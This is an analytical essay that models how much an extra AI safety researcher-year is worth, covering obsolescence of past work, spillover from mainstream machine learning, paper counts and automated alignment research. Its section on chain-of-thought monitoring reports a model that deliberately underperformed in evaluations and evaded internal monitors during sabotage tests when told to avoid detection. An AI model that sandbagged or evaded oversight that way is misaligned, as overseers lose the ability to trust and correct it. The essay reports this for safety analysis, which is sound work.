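
If yearly effort grows at a steady rate g, the useful stock ends up growing at the same rate, so dU/dt equals g · U. Substituting this gives

U = I / (g + δ)

Without obsolescence the stock would be I/g, so the useful share is g/(g + δ). With 21% growth and, purely for illustration, 30% obsolescence, both as continuous rates, that share is 0.21/0.51, or 41%. The 600 people in technical AI safety would then have a useful stock of about 1,200 researcher-years instead of about 3,000, and roughly 350 of them would only be replacing work that had stopped being useful. If headcount then stayed at 600, the useful stock would level off at 600/0.3, or 2,000 researcher-years, which is less than double its current size.

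Suppose people need a solution in five years. By then, e^(−0.3 · 5), or 22%, of a researcher-year done today will still be useful. But the stock of useful work will be only 41% as large as it would have been without obsolescence, and on a logarithmic curve a smaller stock makes each surviving unit worth more. The researcher-year is therefore worth 0.22/0.41, or about 54%, of its value without obsolescence. One done just before the deadline loses nothing and adds to the same smaller stock, so it is worth about 2.4 times its value without obsolescence. The table gives the value of a researcher-year as a percentage of its value without obsolescence, with growth at 21% throughout.

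| Obsolescence rate | Useful share of the stock | Done ten years before the deadline | Done five years before | Done just before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 54% | 90% | 148% |
| 15% | 58% | 38% | 81% | 171% |
| 30% | 41% | 12% | 54% | 243% |
| 50% | 30% | 2% | 28% | 338% |

Obsolescence moves value from early work to late work. At a 30% obsolescence rate, the break-even point is about three years before the deadline, so work done before then loses value and work done after it gains value. The total doesn't change, because on a logarithmic curve a 1% increase in all the work ever done is worth the same with or without obsolescence. Obsolescence therefore matters when deciding when to work, but not when estimating what doubling the whole field would achieve.

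If the difficulty is a fixed number of researcher-years, losing earlier work lowers the chance of success. Under the log-uniform belief that this number is between 1,000 and 1,000,000, losing 59% of the stock removes about 1.3 doublings, which lowers the chance by about 13 percentage points.

### One sudden shift

Earlier work could also become obsolete all at once. Suppose the deadline is again five years away and nothing decays gradually, but in two years developers switch to a new design that makes 60% of all earlier safety work useless. The field then has three years to do new work, and its useful stock of work at the deadline is 68% of what it would have been without the switch. Work done before the switch is worth 59% of what it would otherwise have been, however early it was done. Work done afterwards is worth 1.47 times as much as it would otherwise have been, so a researcher's work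 is worth 2.5 times as much if done the day after the switch rather than the day before.

Fast-growing fields recover quickly because so much of their work is recent. At 21% annual growth, the field regains its earlier stock of useful work in a little over two years, compared with almost sixteen at the 3% that Cotton-Barratt assumed for medicine.

If the switch comes just before the deadline, it lowers the chance of success but leaves the value of an extra researcher-year unchanged. It cuts the results of that year and of all other work by the same proportion, so the extra work is the same share of the total as before. This assumes the extra work is typical of the field. An extra researcher-year whose results would survive the switch intact would be worth 2.5 times as much.

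Random shifts in machine learning can reduce the value of earlier safety work by the same average amount as steady decay. If a shift comes every three years on average and makes 90% of existing work useless, the expected value of a researcher-year falls at a rate of 30% a year. But work done five years before a deadline has a 19% chance of keeping all its value until then, and otherwise keeps a tenth or less.

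### Nearsightedness

Toby Ord called this problem nearsightedness in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how best to reduce it. In his example, someone spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find that AI wasn't the biggest risk, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that regulation mattered more than research. Mainstream AI researchers might also have done the work anyway.

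Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He put most of the risk from AI at least 25 to 35 years away. A tenfold loss over that period is 7 to 9% a year, well below the 30% in the example. Some of that loss also comes from work that mainstream researchers would have done anyway, rather than from obsolescence. The results of that work are still useful to the field, and only the extra researcher's contribution is lost.

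Cotton-Barratt accounted for nearsightedness in his 2015 comparison of early and late AI. He multiplied the value of an extra unit of work by a relevance factor, which compares work done now with work done when AI is nearly here. He also weighted everyone else's work by relevance. In the notation above, the relevance factor is e^(−δt), where t is the time to the deadline, and the weighted total is U.

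The estimates Cotton-Barratt collected imply much slower decay than Ord's. The median was that today's work is 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to late AI. That is a loss of only 1.2% a year between the midpoints of his two periods, 10 and 45 years ahead, and the highest of the five estimates gives 3.1%. A steady loss of 30% a year would make the ratio more than 30,000. His colleagues may have expected most safety work to last, or they may have expected it to lose value quickly at first and then stop. Five estimates made without discussion aren't enough to tell which. The Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, a summary of his grant of about $120,000, describes his later plan to look for evidence by estimating nearsightedness from historical predictions of how people would deal with coming challenges.

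Cotton-Barratt argued that uncertainty about the deadline is a reason to do some direct research soon, even though nearsightedness seems to favour waiting. With logarithmic returns, this uncertainty can outweigh obsolescence. Suppose the deadline has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already waited. Delaying a researcher-year by one year then lowers its expected value by 23%, because it would join a larger stock of research and might come too late. The obsolescence rate doesn't change that figure, since the wait for the deadline would be just as uncertain next year as it is today. With 30% obsolescence, a researcher-year done today is worth 13% more than it would be with none, because the early deadlines, when the work is still fresh, count for most. The case for waiting therefore depends on knowing roughly when the deadline is.

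Valuing late work more highly also assumes that people can do it quickly. Ord gave "serial depth" as a reason to start earlier, meaning that some research has to go through a long series of stages that extra people at the end can't do all at once. He felt less certain about this consideration than about his others.

### What language models changed

Cotton-Barratt gave writing down a concrete description of human values as an example of a problem of unknown difficulty. Large language models then gained a working knowledge of ordinary human values from text, without anyone writing such a description, which made the task seem less urgent. It is debatable how much earlier work this made irrelevant. Some researchers think the main problem has hardly changed, because a capable system would understand human values anyway and the hard part was always getting it to act on them.

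Learning from human preferences carried over much better. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing system and asked which behaviour they preferred. The researchers trained a model to predict the answers and used its predictions as the reward for training the system. OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and it became a standard step in training chatbots.

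The method survived because it only requires a person to compare two examples of behaviour, whatever kind of system produced them. It will lose value where people can't tell which example is better, as is likely with systems more capable than their overseers. Work that lasts also isn't necessarily beneficial. Dickens's complaint that past safety research made AI easier to sell could apply to this method more than to most safety research.

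### A method that failed a test

For several years, sparse autoencoders looked like one of the most promising tools in mechanistic interpretability. They break a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers hope that each component will match a concept people can understand. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful for detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The test included jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals) that weren't in the detectors' training data.

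The team compared autoencoder-based detectors with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on a model's internal activity. The probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector based on a single autoencoder component couldn't fit even the training examples. One using about 20 components could, but it did distinctly worse than the probes on new jailbreaks. Further training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

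Smith and colleagues gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. They said their own result alone wouldn't have changed their priorities, but several other groups had found similar weaknesses. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match the autoencoders even on tasks where the autoencoders had first looked promising. That team shares members with Smith's, so the two results aren't fully independent. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a separate group (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true components were known, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those components.

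This loss differs from one caused by a shift in machine learning. Researchers found that the autoencoders had been less useful than people hoped, not that language models had changed in a way that made them stop working. An accurate effort stock would therefore have counted the work at a lower value from the start. Some of the work was still valuable. The DeepMind team used the autoencoders to find misleading patterns in its own dataset and kept them as a tool for investigating puzzling behaviour. The comparison also showed how well a method that needed far fewer resources worked.

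Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, wrote in the discussion under *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025) that research such as mechanistic interpretability can come into and go out of fashion within a few years. She gave this as one reason why cost-effectiveness estimates are less useful in AI safety than in global health. But a method can go out of fashion and still work, so counting the researchers who have left a topic would overstate how much of its work has become obsolete.

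### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act. Overseers can read this text, known as the chain of thought, for signs that a model intends to misbehave. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended investing in this monitoring but warned that it might be fragile. Early results were encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' lack of control over their written reasoning as reassuring, because it makes it hard for them to hide anything there.

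Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

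These findings come mostly from tests in which people told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and reports that it is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. Some of that drop could be misbehaviour the monitors missed, though OpenAI's other alignment tests also favoured Astra.

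Part of the cause may be a recent change to the architecture of OpenAI's models. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that the change lets the models think for longer before producing each piece of the chain of thought, so less of the reasoning may appear in writing. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) linked better initial training and some architectural changes to better reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could also give models more control over what they write. OpenAI used imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but expects monitoring to get harder as models become more capable. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the same trend in the institute's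 own tests of models before release.

The loss so far is partial. OpenAI still monitors chains of thought and has extended its monitoring for misalignment to all external uses in which Astra operates tools. But ordinary progress in AI seems to be causing the loss, so it looks more like steady decay than a single shift. A change in machine learning also made this monitoring possible, because overseers had no such reasoning to read until developers trained models to produce it. A shift can therefore make some safety work more valuable and other work obsolete.

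### Results, skills and institutions

A researcher-year produces skills and concepts as well as results. After the disappointing tests, the DeepMind team planned to study differences between models, as well as models that deceive and models that reason at length. Much of what its members had learned about interpreting a model's internal activity would still be useful in that work. Concepts can also outlast methods. For example, the idea that a system may exploit flaws in its reward is older than today's language models but also applies to them.

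Even a small lasting share of the work's value makes a big difference over long periods. Suppose a quarter of each researcher-year's value lasts indefinitely, the rest decays at 30% a year, and growth is again 21%. Work done five years before the deadline is then worth 75% of what it would be worth without obsolescence, compared with 54% if everything decays. For work done ten years before, the figures are 51% and 12%. For an analyst thinking a decade ahead, the share that lasts therefore matters more than how fast the rest decays.

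Ord recommended concentrating early effort on resources that people can redirect later, such as money, political influence and advocates. He also favoured recruiting, because he thought an hour of building a movement could lead to a hundred hours of work later. If those recruits do new research close to the deadline, the recruiter's own results can be out of date without much loss. Ord still saw a role for early research on specific risks, mainly to find out which risks are credible, attract academics and give a new movement something concrete to show.

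Skills and institutions can also be lost as experienced people leave the field and organisations close. The Future of Humanity Institute, which published Cotton-Barratt's report, closed in 2024. Ord thought it particularly important to reduce the risk that an organisation or movement collapses. A funder who assumes that skills and institutions are permanent will therefore overvalue early work.

### How fast industrial research loses value

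Economists estimate a similar rate for business research. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis assumed in its main 2006 estimates that research loses 15% of its value each year, and so loses half in a little over four years. In 2007 it reviewed the literature and chose a separate rate for each industry, including 16.5% for computers and electronics and 18% for transportation equipment.

These rates are a loose guide to AI safety. A company's research loses commercial value when a competitor copies it, even though the knowledge is just as useful. Safety researchers care whether a result still helps anyone, which suggests a lower rate. But AI systems change faster than cars do, which suggests a higher one. At 15%, work done five years before a deadline keeps 81% of its value. That correction is minor compared with the tenfold spread in guesses about the effect of a doubling. At 30% over ten years,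 the correction is eightfold, so it matters about as much as the choice of guess.

Data from mature fields already reflect some of this loss, because earlier research becomes less useful there too. When research grows steadily and earlier work loses value at a steady rate, the loss doesn't change the fitted curve, so the measured gain per doubling already accounts for it. Applying that gain to AI safety and then reducing it for the same kind of decay would count the loss twice.

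The allowance becomes wrong when growth changes. If chip companies had held their research at its 2014 level, and knowledge lost 16.5% of its usefulness a year, the stock of useful knowledge would have risen by about 40% before levelling off. At five doublings of density for each doubling of the stock, density would have doubled about two and a half more times and then stopped rising. Without obsolescence, it would have doubled five times in the first 15 years and continued to rise.

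Sudden shifts are mostly missing from the records because the economists left out fields, such as lighting, in which one technology replaced another. A forecaster who applies the chip record to AI safety should therefore account separately for the chance that developers adopt a design that current safety methods don't fit.

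## Counting mainstream machine learning in the effort stock

Safety researchers rely on software, models and training methods that other people in machine learning built, and some of those people work on problems that overlap with safety. On a logarithmic curve, leaving this mainstream work out of the effort stock makes an extra safety researcher look more valuable. An analyst can include part of it with a spillover weight, w, which is how much one researcher-year of mainstream machine learning adds to the safety effort stock, as a fraction of one safety researcher-year. With N for dedicated safety effort and M for mainstream effort, the effective stock is

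E = N + w · M

Suppose, for illustration, that 600 people work on safety, 100,000 work in mainstream machine learning, and w is 1%. The mainstream then counts as 1,000 safety researchers, for an effective total of 1,600. An extra safety researcher is worth 600/1,600, or 37.5%, of what we would estimate if we counted only the 600. If w is 0.1%, the figure is 86%, and if w is 10%, it is 6%. In each case, the percentage equals the dedicated field's share of all effective safety effort.

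Using headcounts instead of stocks gives the right answer only if both fields have grown at the same rate. If safety has grown 21% a year and the mainstream 10%, the mainstream has more past work per current researcher. The dedicated stock is then about 3,100 researcher-years out of an effective total of 13,600, so its share falls from 37.5% to 23%.

The correction also depends on which total the analyst imagined doubling. If the analyst guessed that doubling the safety field from 600 to 1,200, with the mainstream unchanged, would remove 10 points of risk, the effective total rises from 1,600 to 2,200. That is 0.46 of a doubling, so fully doubling the effective total would remove about 22 points, and an extra researcher is worth 82% of the narrow estimate. Cutting the value to 37.5% would correct for the mainstream twice, because the original guess already allowed for it. Users of the 2015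 tool were likely to make guesses of this kind, because it asked what doubling the safety community would achieve.

### Leech's model of academic work

In 2017, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on making AI safe. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, argued that such figures were too low because they left out relevant academic research. He put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000 and filtered their work through four percentages:

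- C, the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, meaning what systems can do;
- S, the share that goes into short-term safety, such as making existing systems reliable;
- CS, the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety;
- SL, the share of short-term safety work that also helps with controlling much more advanced systems.

The relevant share of academic AI work is

C · CS · SL + S · SL

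Leech then assumed that a unit of this relevant work was 80% less effective than a unit of explicit work on advanced AI, so the spillover weight is a fifth of the relevant share. If C were 90%, S 10%, CS 5% and SL 10% (illustrative values, not his), the relevant share would be 1.45% and the weight 0.29%. About 94,000 academics would then contribute the same as 270 dedicated researchers.

SL multiplies both terms, so the whole contribution is zero if short-term safety work has no bearing on advanced systems. Leech acknowledged this, but thought that at least some work on current systems would transfer. His example was transparency research, which helps people see what a model has learned. It featured in 6 of 11 proposals for aligning advanced AI that he had seen summarised.

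Leech concluded that academics contribute at least as much, to an order of magnitude, as the safety researchers associated with effective altruism. One round-up of safety research from 2019 included about 110 researchers. 94,000 academics would match them at a weight of only 0.12%, which requires 0.6% of academic AI work to be relevant. Leech was highly confident that the contribution was notable but had low confidence in the particular estimates, and he later wrote that the numbers were wrong and the argument was sound.

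His model describes the field in 2020. It leaves out every academic discipline except computer science, as well as industry, which he thought published about a tenth as much AI research as academia. It also leaves out some advantages of universities, including senior researchers who can train others, influence on policy and access to government funding.

Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI*, adapted the method for 80,000 Hours, narrowing the relevant share to direct work on existential risk. This gave a mean of 580 full-time equivalents in technical safety, with a 90% range of 125 to 1,848. Two estimates from lists of organisations had means of 196 and 267. Hilton combined all three with a geometric mean to reduce the influence of any one method. But the estimates differ partly because they count different people, and averaging them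 doesn't determine who belongs in the stock. On a logarithmic curve, the 90% range alone leaves the value of an additional researcher uncertain by a factor of about 15.

### The wider field and the problem itself

Most of the commenters who disagreed with Leech thought the 80% discount was too small. One estimated that the dedicated community did about 70% of all safety work, weighted by value. This commenter believed that alignment needs focused attention and that people with other aims would rarely help with its core problems. If the estimate is right, an extra safety researcher is worth 70% of the narrow estimate, however many academics there are. Another commenter was unsure how much usefulness research loses when its author has never considered catastrophic risk. The loss might be 10% or 98%, and a researcher-year would be worth 45 times as much in the first case as in the second.

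A third commenter wanted the model to distinguish improving the wider field from working on the problem itself. General tools and theory make a nearby problem easier, but they are unlikely to solve a hard one that the field isn't focusing on. As a field grows, it branches, so a smaller share of new work falls near any particular problem. On this view, past work in machine learning may deserve a substantial weight and future work a much lower one. If the first 100,000 researcher-years had an average weight of 1% and the next 100,000 average 0.2%, mainstream work has added 1,000 weighted researcher-years to the effort stock so far, but doubling that work would add only 200 more.

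This distinction also casts doubt on adding the two kinds of work together. In the formula for E, enough mainstream research can replace safety research entirely. If safety researchers need general tools and the tools can't solve the problem without them, a better model might be

B = a · log₂ N + c · log₂ M + constant

where a and c are the gains from doubling each kind of work. The slope with respect to N is a/(N · ln 2), which doesn't contain M. Mainstream research still increases the total benefit, but it doesn't reduce the value of an extra safety researcher at all.

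Some mainstream work clearly replaces safety work. A commenter who was installing AI models in hospital radiology clinics described building additional models to detect unusual images and check that a scan showed the right body part. Companies have strong commercial reasons to solve reliability problems like these, so a safety researcher who works on them adds relatively little.

Formal verification looks more like a complement. Its practitioners prove that a program meets a precise specification, but as another commenter pointed out, nobody has a specification for "is aligned" or even for recognising kittens. More work on proofs adds little to safety until someone writes one, at which point decades of mainstream work on proofs become useful. A single spillover weight for all of machine learning averages over both cases, and an extra researcher is worth more in areas that a solution requires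 and the mainstream neglects.

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours argued that almost every cause receives indirect help from a larger field. Counting these spillovers only for AI safety would unfairly lower its rank, he said, and counting them for every cause would change the ranking only if AI safety's were proportionally larger. Leech replied that the absolute level still matters to people in the field, who need to know whether thousands of others are about to join them.

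### Counting safety papers

More recent evidence comes from publications. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes:

- AI safety, meaning misalignment and the risks of frontier systems;
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability;
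- ethics and fairness;
- general capabilities.

The safety class contains 2,328 papers. Safety papers made up 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure doesn't yet include NeurIPS. Interpretability is the largest topic with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned, has only 9.

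The study then searched the full texts for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers were linked to at least one of them, compared with 150 of 954 in the partial data for 2026. The share of these tracked papers fell from 56% to 16%, while their number rose thirtyfold. The 56% is unreliable because it is based on only nine papers, and the search checked only first-page affiliations and part of the acknowledgements. But the study estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations, and including them would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

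These figures seem to contradict Transformer's observation that AI companies and non-profits increasingly do the safety work that universities might have done. Most of the growth came from outside the tracked organisations, which include the big AI companies. Both could be right, because safety organisations release much of their work as reports, preprints and blog posts, which the study doesn't cover.

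If all 954 papers were equally useful, an analyst who counted only the tracked ones would overestimate the value of an extra researcher by a factor of about six. If each untracked paper were worth a fifth as much as a tracked one, as in Leech's discount, the tracked papers would make up 48% of the effective total and the overestimate would be a factor of two. The study doesn't establish which assumption is closer to the truth, because it has no score for how much a paper reduces existential risk. Language models' ratings of this were poor, and people's ratings sometimes conflicted.

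*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* found its papers through citations instead. It began with about 350 known safety papers, collected roughly 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and had an AI model select the ones it was confident were about safety. The database holds close to 4,000 papers. Its creator thinks most of them are not substantive, and blames an academic system that rewards novelty and citations more than usefulness.

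### Why the totals differ

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, counts far more safety articles than the conference study. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 English-language safety articles from 2018 to 2023, or 2% of all AI research, and finds that yearly output grew 312% over that period. ETO's newer page, *AI safety*, covers 2019 to 2024 and attributes 11,829 articles, or 21% of the total, to authors at American organisations, which implies a total of about 56,000. The conference study found 585 safety papers in those same six years.

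That is a nearly hundredfold difference, and most of it comes from which papers each project searched. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up about 10% of AI research, so ETO must be searching around two million AI articles. The three conferences accepted 31,566 papers from 2019 to 2024, about a sixtieth as many. Safety's share is less than 3% in one collection and about 2% in the other.

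The shares are similar, but the definitions behind them are very different. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes any research focused on making AI systems do their intended jobs with minimal harmful side effects in real use, a definition it calls "broad by design". This covers explainability and bias, which the conference study puts in other classes, as well as user training and how systems coordinate with people. A method for stopping a credit-scoring system from discriminating by race would count. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* lists algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (corrupting the examples a model learns from) among the prominent topics in an earlier edition.

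A much narrower rule selects work by its author's motive. A maintainer of the *TAI safety bibliographic database*, which lists research on the safety of transformative AI, called some well-regarded papers borderline because their authors would probably have written them even if nobody worried about transformative AI. This rule is sensible for deciding who belongs to the dedicated field but wrong for the effort stock, because a useful result helps with the problem whatever its author's reasons.

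The boundary of safety research matters so much because the mainstream field is so large. A change in the definition that brought in just 1% of two million articles would add 20,000 papers, more than a third of ETO's total. Classification errors can have the same effect. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand to develop the classifier, and a second group agreed with their labels on 75% of a sample of 256. In tests, 73% of the articles the classifier flagged were about safety, and it found 80% of the safety articles. At those rates the errors nearly cancel, and the true total would be about 8% lower than the count. But ETO chose many of the labelled articles because they seemed likely to concern safety. Safety articles are rarer among AI articles in general, so a larger share of those flagged there could be mistakes.

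The choice of what to count affects the field's measured growth as well as its measured size. The yearly output that ETO counted doubled about twice in five years, while the conference count doubled more than five times from 2019 to 2024. Technical headcount doubles 1.4 times in five years at the 21% annual growth that *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* found. If someone could measure how much risk fell over five years, their estimate of the reduction per doubling would be nearly four times as high with headcount as with conference papers.

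### When mainstream progress makes the problem harder

So far mainstream research has only helped. But it also produces more capable systems, which may be harder to control, and so it could raise the amount of safety work required. Suppose difficulty is proportional to M^γ, where γ is the percentage by which difficulty rises when mainstream effort rises by 1%. With b points for each doubling of effort relative to difficulty, the chance of success is

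P = b · log₂((N + w · M) / M^γ) + constant

The table uses the earlier example, with 600 in safety, 100,000 in the mainstream, a weight of 1% and 10 points per doubling.

| γ | Change in the chance of success if only the mainstream doubles | If the mainstream and safety both double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +7 points | +10 |
| 0.5 | +2 | +5 |
| 1 | −3 | 0 |

With a γ of 1, the safety field has to grow as fast as the mainstream just to keep the chance of success constant. An analyst who counted the spillovers but left out the added difficulty would forecast a 10-point gain instead.

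Yet γ has no effect on the value of an extra safety researcher in this model, because the logarithm turns difficulty into a separate term that an extra researcher doesn't change. After the mainstream doubles, an extra researcher's value falls to 1,600/2,600, or 62%, of what it was, whether or not the problem has become harder. This result depends on having very little idea how hard the problem is. Under the narrower bell curve in the discussion of difficulty thresholds, doubling the difficulty would cut the value of a researcher-year at a stock of 3,000 to 13% of what it was, because the stock would fall even further short of what a solution is likely to need.

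Safety research can also speed up capabilities, which is one way it could do net harm. One of Leech's commenters argued that work by dedicated safety researchers nearly always helps safety more than capabilities, while most mainstream work is neutral or favours capabilities. Leech mentioned a counterexample from Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance: better ways of designing rewards make systems safer and more useful, but could do harm if nobody makes similar progress on getting systems to adopt the intended goals. Companies have an incentive to do some alignment work because they can't sell systems that ignore instructions. But weak alignment might be enough for today's products, and revenue from those products could help pay for much more capable systems.

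The model gives a rough idea of how large this effect would have to be for an extra safety researcher to do harm. With a γ of 1, the fraction inside the logarithm simplifies to N/M + w, so the chance of success depends only on the ratio of safety work to mainstream work. A safety researcher who also advances capabilities as much as v mainstream researchers improves this ratio as long as v is less than M/N, which is 167 here. Few researchers advance capabilities that much, but someone who invents a training method that the whole industry adopts might. If γ is below 0.625, the researcher is not harmful at the margin however much they advance capabilities, because mainstream progress in the model is then itself good for safety.

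That last result should make people suspicious of the model, which doesn't include a deadline for safety research. Faster progress in capabilities leaves less time for that research. If a capabilities result brought the deadline forward by a week, a field of 600 people would lose about 12 researcher-years of work. Bringing it forward by a day would lose 1.6 researcher-years, so someone who did that while making a contribution worth one researcher-year would do more harm than good.

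### Outside knowledge in the older records

The studies of mature fields also leave out outside research that contributed to progress. The semiconductor data include research at chip firms and equipment makers, but those firms also used university physics, materials science and better software. Crop breeders used advances in genetics that were not counted as spending on corn.

Leaving this work out wouldn't change the estimated returns if it grew as fast as the research inside the field, because total effort would then double just as often. If it grew at a different rate, the estimate would be wrong. Suppose that in 1971 outside knowledge contributed as much to chips as the industry's own research, and that it then grew 4-fold while industry research grew 18-fold. Total effort would have grown 11-fold, and chip density would have doubled about six times per doubling of effort instead of five.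 If outside knowledge had grown 50-fold, density would have doubled about four times per doubling of effort.

Anyone who applies such a curve to AI safety therefore has to count effort the same way in both fields. A gain per doubling estimated from industry research alone already includes the effect of outside help the industry received as it grew. Applying that estimate to an effective stock that includes mainstream machine learning would count outside help as effort in AI safety but not in chipmaking. Using the dedicated stock for both is more consistent, but it assumes that AI safety gets proportionally as much outside help as chipmaking did. Semiconductor firms made up most of their own field, whereas the example above has 167 mainstream researchers for each AI safety researcher.

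## Automated alignment research and jumps of several orders of magnitude

If AI systems learn to do alignment research as well as people, the effort stock could grow much faster than it ever has through hiring, because a company with enough computing power can run thousands of copies of one model at once. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. By comparison, the whole technical safety field had about 600 people in 2025.

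A thousandfold increase in the stock is almost exactly ten doublings. If each doubling removes 5% of the remaining risk, a figure that began as a supposition in a forum comment, the increase leaves 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of the risk and removes 40%. If each doubling removes 10%, the increase removes 65%. Under the absolute model, ten doublings that each removed 10 percentage points would remove all of the risk.

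These figures treat a thousand copies working for one year as equal to one researcher working for a thousand years. The copies will probably achieve less, because they duplicate each other's work and can't build on results that nobody has yet. If effective research effort grows only as the square root of the amount of parallel work, a thousandfold increase in parallel work raises effective effort about 32-fold, or five doublings. This square-root relationship corresponds to a λ of 0.5 in the growth model used for chips and software. The table also gives the λ of 0.39 estimated for chess engines.

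| How parallel work counts | A thousandfold increase is worth | Doublings | Risk removed at 5% per doubling | Risk removed at 10% per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full | 1,000-fold | 10 | 40% | 65% |
| As its square root | 32-fold | 5 | 23% | 41% |
| As in chess | 15-fold | 3.9 | 18% | 34% |

The discount is right only if the 5 to 10% figure applies to work done at a constant pace. If it applies to doublings that came from a growing headcount, it already includes some of the loss from parallel work, and cutting ten doublings to five would count most of that loss twice. The commenter who suggested the figure didn't specify which case it applies to.

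After a jump in yearly effort, the total stock of research also takes time to catch up. If the field went overnight from 600 researchers to the equivalent of 600,000, its stock of about 3,000 researcher-years would double four times in the first month and almost eight times in the first year, but it would take five years to double ten times. If the deadline came one year after the jump and parallel work counted in full, the field would remove 32 to 55% of the risk, instead of the 40 to 65% it would remove with ten doublings.

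Companies that automate safety research will also automate capabilities research. In the model from the previous section, if difficulty rises in proportion to mainstream effort, growing both kinds of research a thousandfold doesn't change the chance of success, which rises only if safety's share does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic gave safety about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July 2026, but about 12% of the computing for AI-driven research. If AI came to do all the research and the 12% held, safety research would roughly double relative to capabilities research. Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure of a company's focus on safety, because safety research can take a lot of time without using much computing power.

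### Outside the range of the records

The mature-field data can't confirm any of these figures. Semiconductor research rose 18-fold in 43 years, a little over four doublings, and the largest rise in crop research was 23-fold in 40 years. Ten doublings in five years would be more than twice as many as in either case, at about twenty times the pace.

Because chip research grew so steadily, we also can't tell from its record how much is lost when many people work at once. The record only fixes the ratio of λ to β at about 5, where β sets how quickly progress gets harder. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.2 fits the record, and so does a λ of 0.5 with a β of 0.1, but the two pairs give very different predictions for a sudden jump. If chip companies did a thousand times their usual research for one year, transistor density would double about 31 times with the first pair and about 11 times with the second.

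Both predictions may be far too high. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that standard growth models allow arbitrarily fast progress given enough researchers. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. He proposes that research is limited either by the number of researchers or by the technology for dividing, coordinating and recombining their work, whichever is scarcer. He thinks researchers have usually been scarcer. If so, the historical records come from fields well below the limit set by that technology, and can't show how high the limit is.

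The data on research returns also come from human researchers. To calibrate their model, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental computing into one measure of effort, so that they can use data on human research to predict what AI research will achieve. Extending a curve from semiconductors to automated safety research requires the same assumption. AI research could achieve more than the curve predicts, because a new copy of a model can start with everything an earlier copy had learned, without the years of training a human researcher needs. It could also achieve less, because copies tend to make the same mistakes.

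### Adding to the stock or multiplying it

A possible surge matters to people deciding whether to do safety research now. If automated effort adds to the stock, and the stock grows a thousandfold before the deadline, a researcher-year done today is worth about a thousandth of what it would otherwise be. In the relative model its value falls further, by a factor of about 1,700 at 5% per doubling and 2,900 at 10%.

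The forum post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* argues that this additive model underlies two common opinions. One is that most of the important safety work will happen at "crunch time", when AI can do it, so work done now is marginal. The other is that campaigning for a pause in AI development does more good than research. A pause can't last forever, so its advocates seem to assume that research will go faster later.

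The post contrasts this with a multiplicative model, in which human experts manage AI systems that work like graduate students. The bottleneck is then how well people can direct the work and judge the results, and whatever they learn today makes the later automated work more productive. The post suggests that what they learn could be worth ten times as much at crunch time.

With H for human effort and A for automated effort, the two models are

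additive: E = H + A, so one more unit of H is worth an amount proportional to 1/(H + A)

multiplicative: E = H^a · A^c, so one more unit of H is worth an amount proportional to a/H

where a and c are constants. Automated effort drops out of the second result, just as mainstream research did when it complemented safety work, so a thousandfold increase in A leaves the value of a human researcher unchanged.

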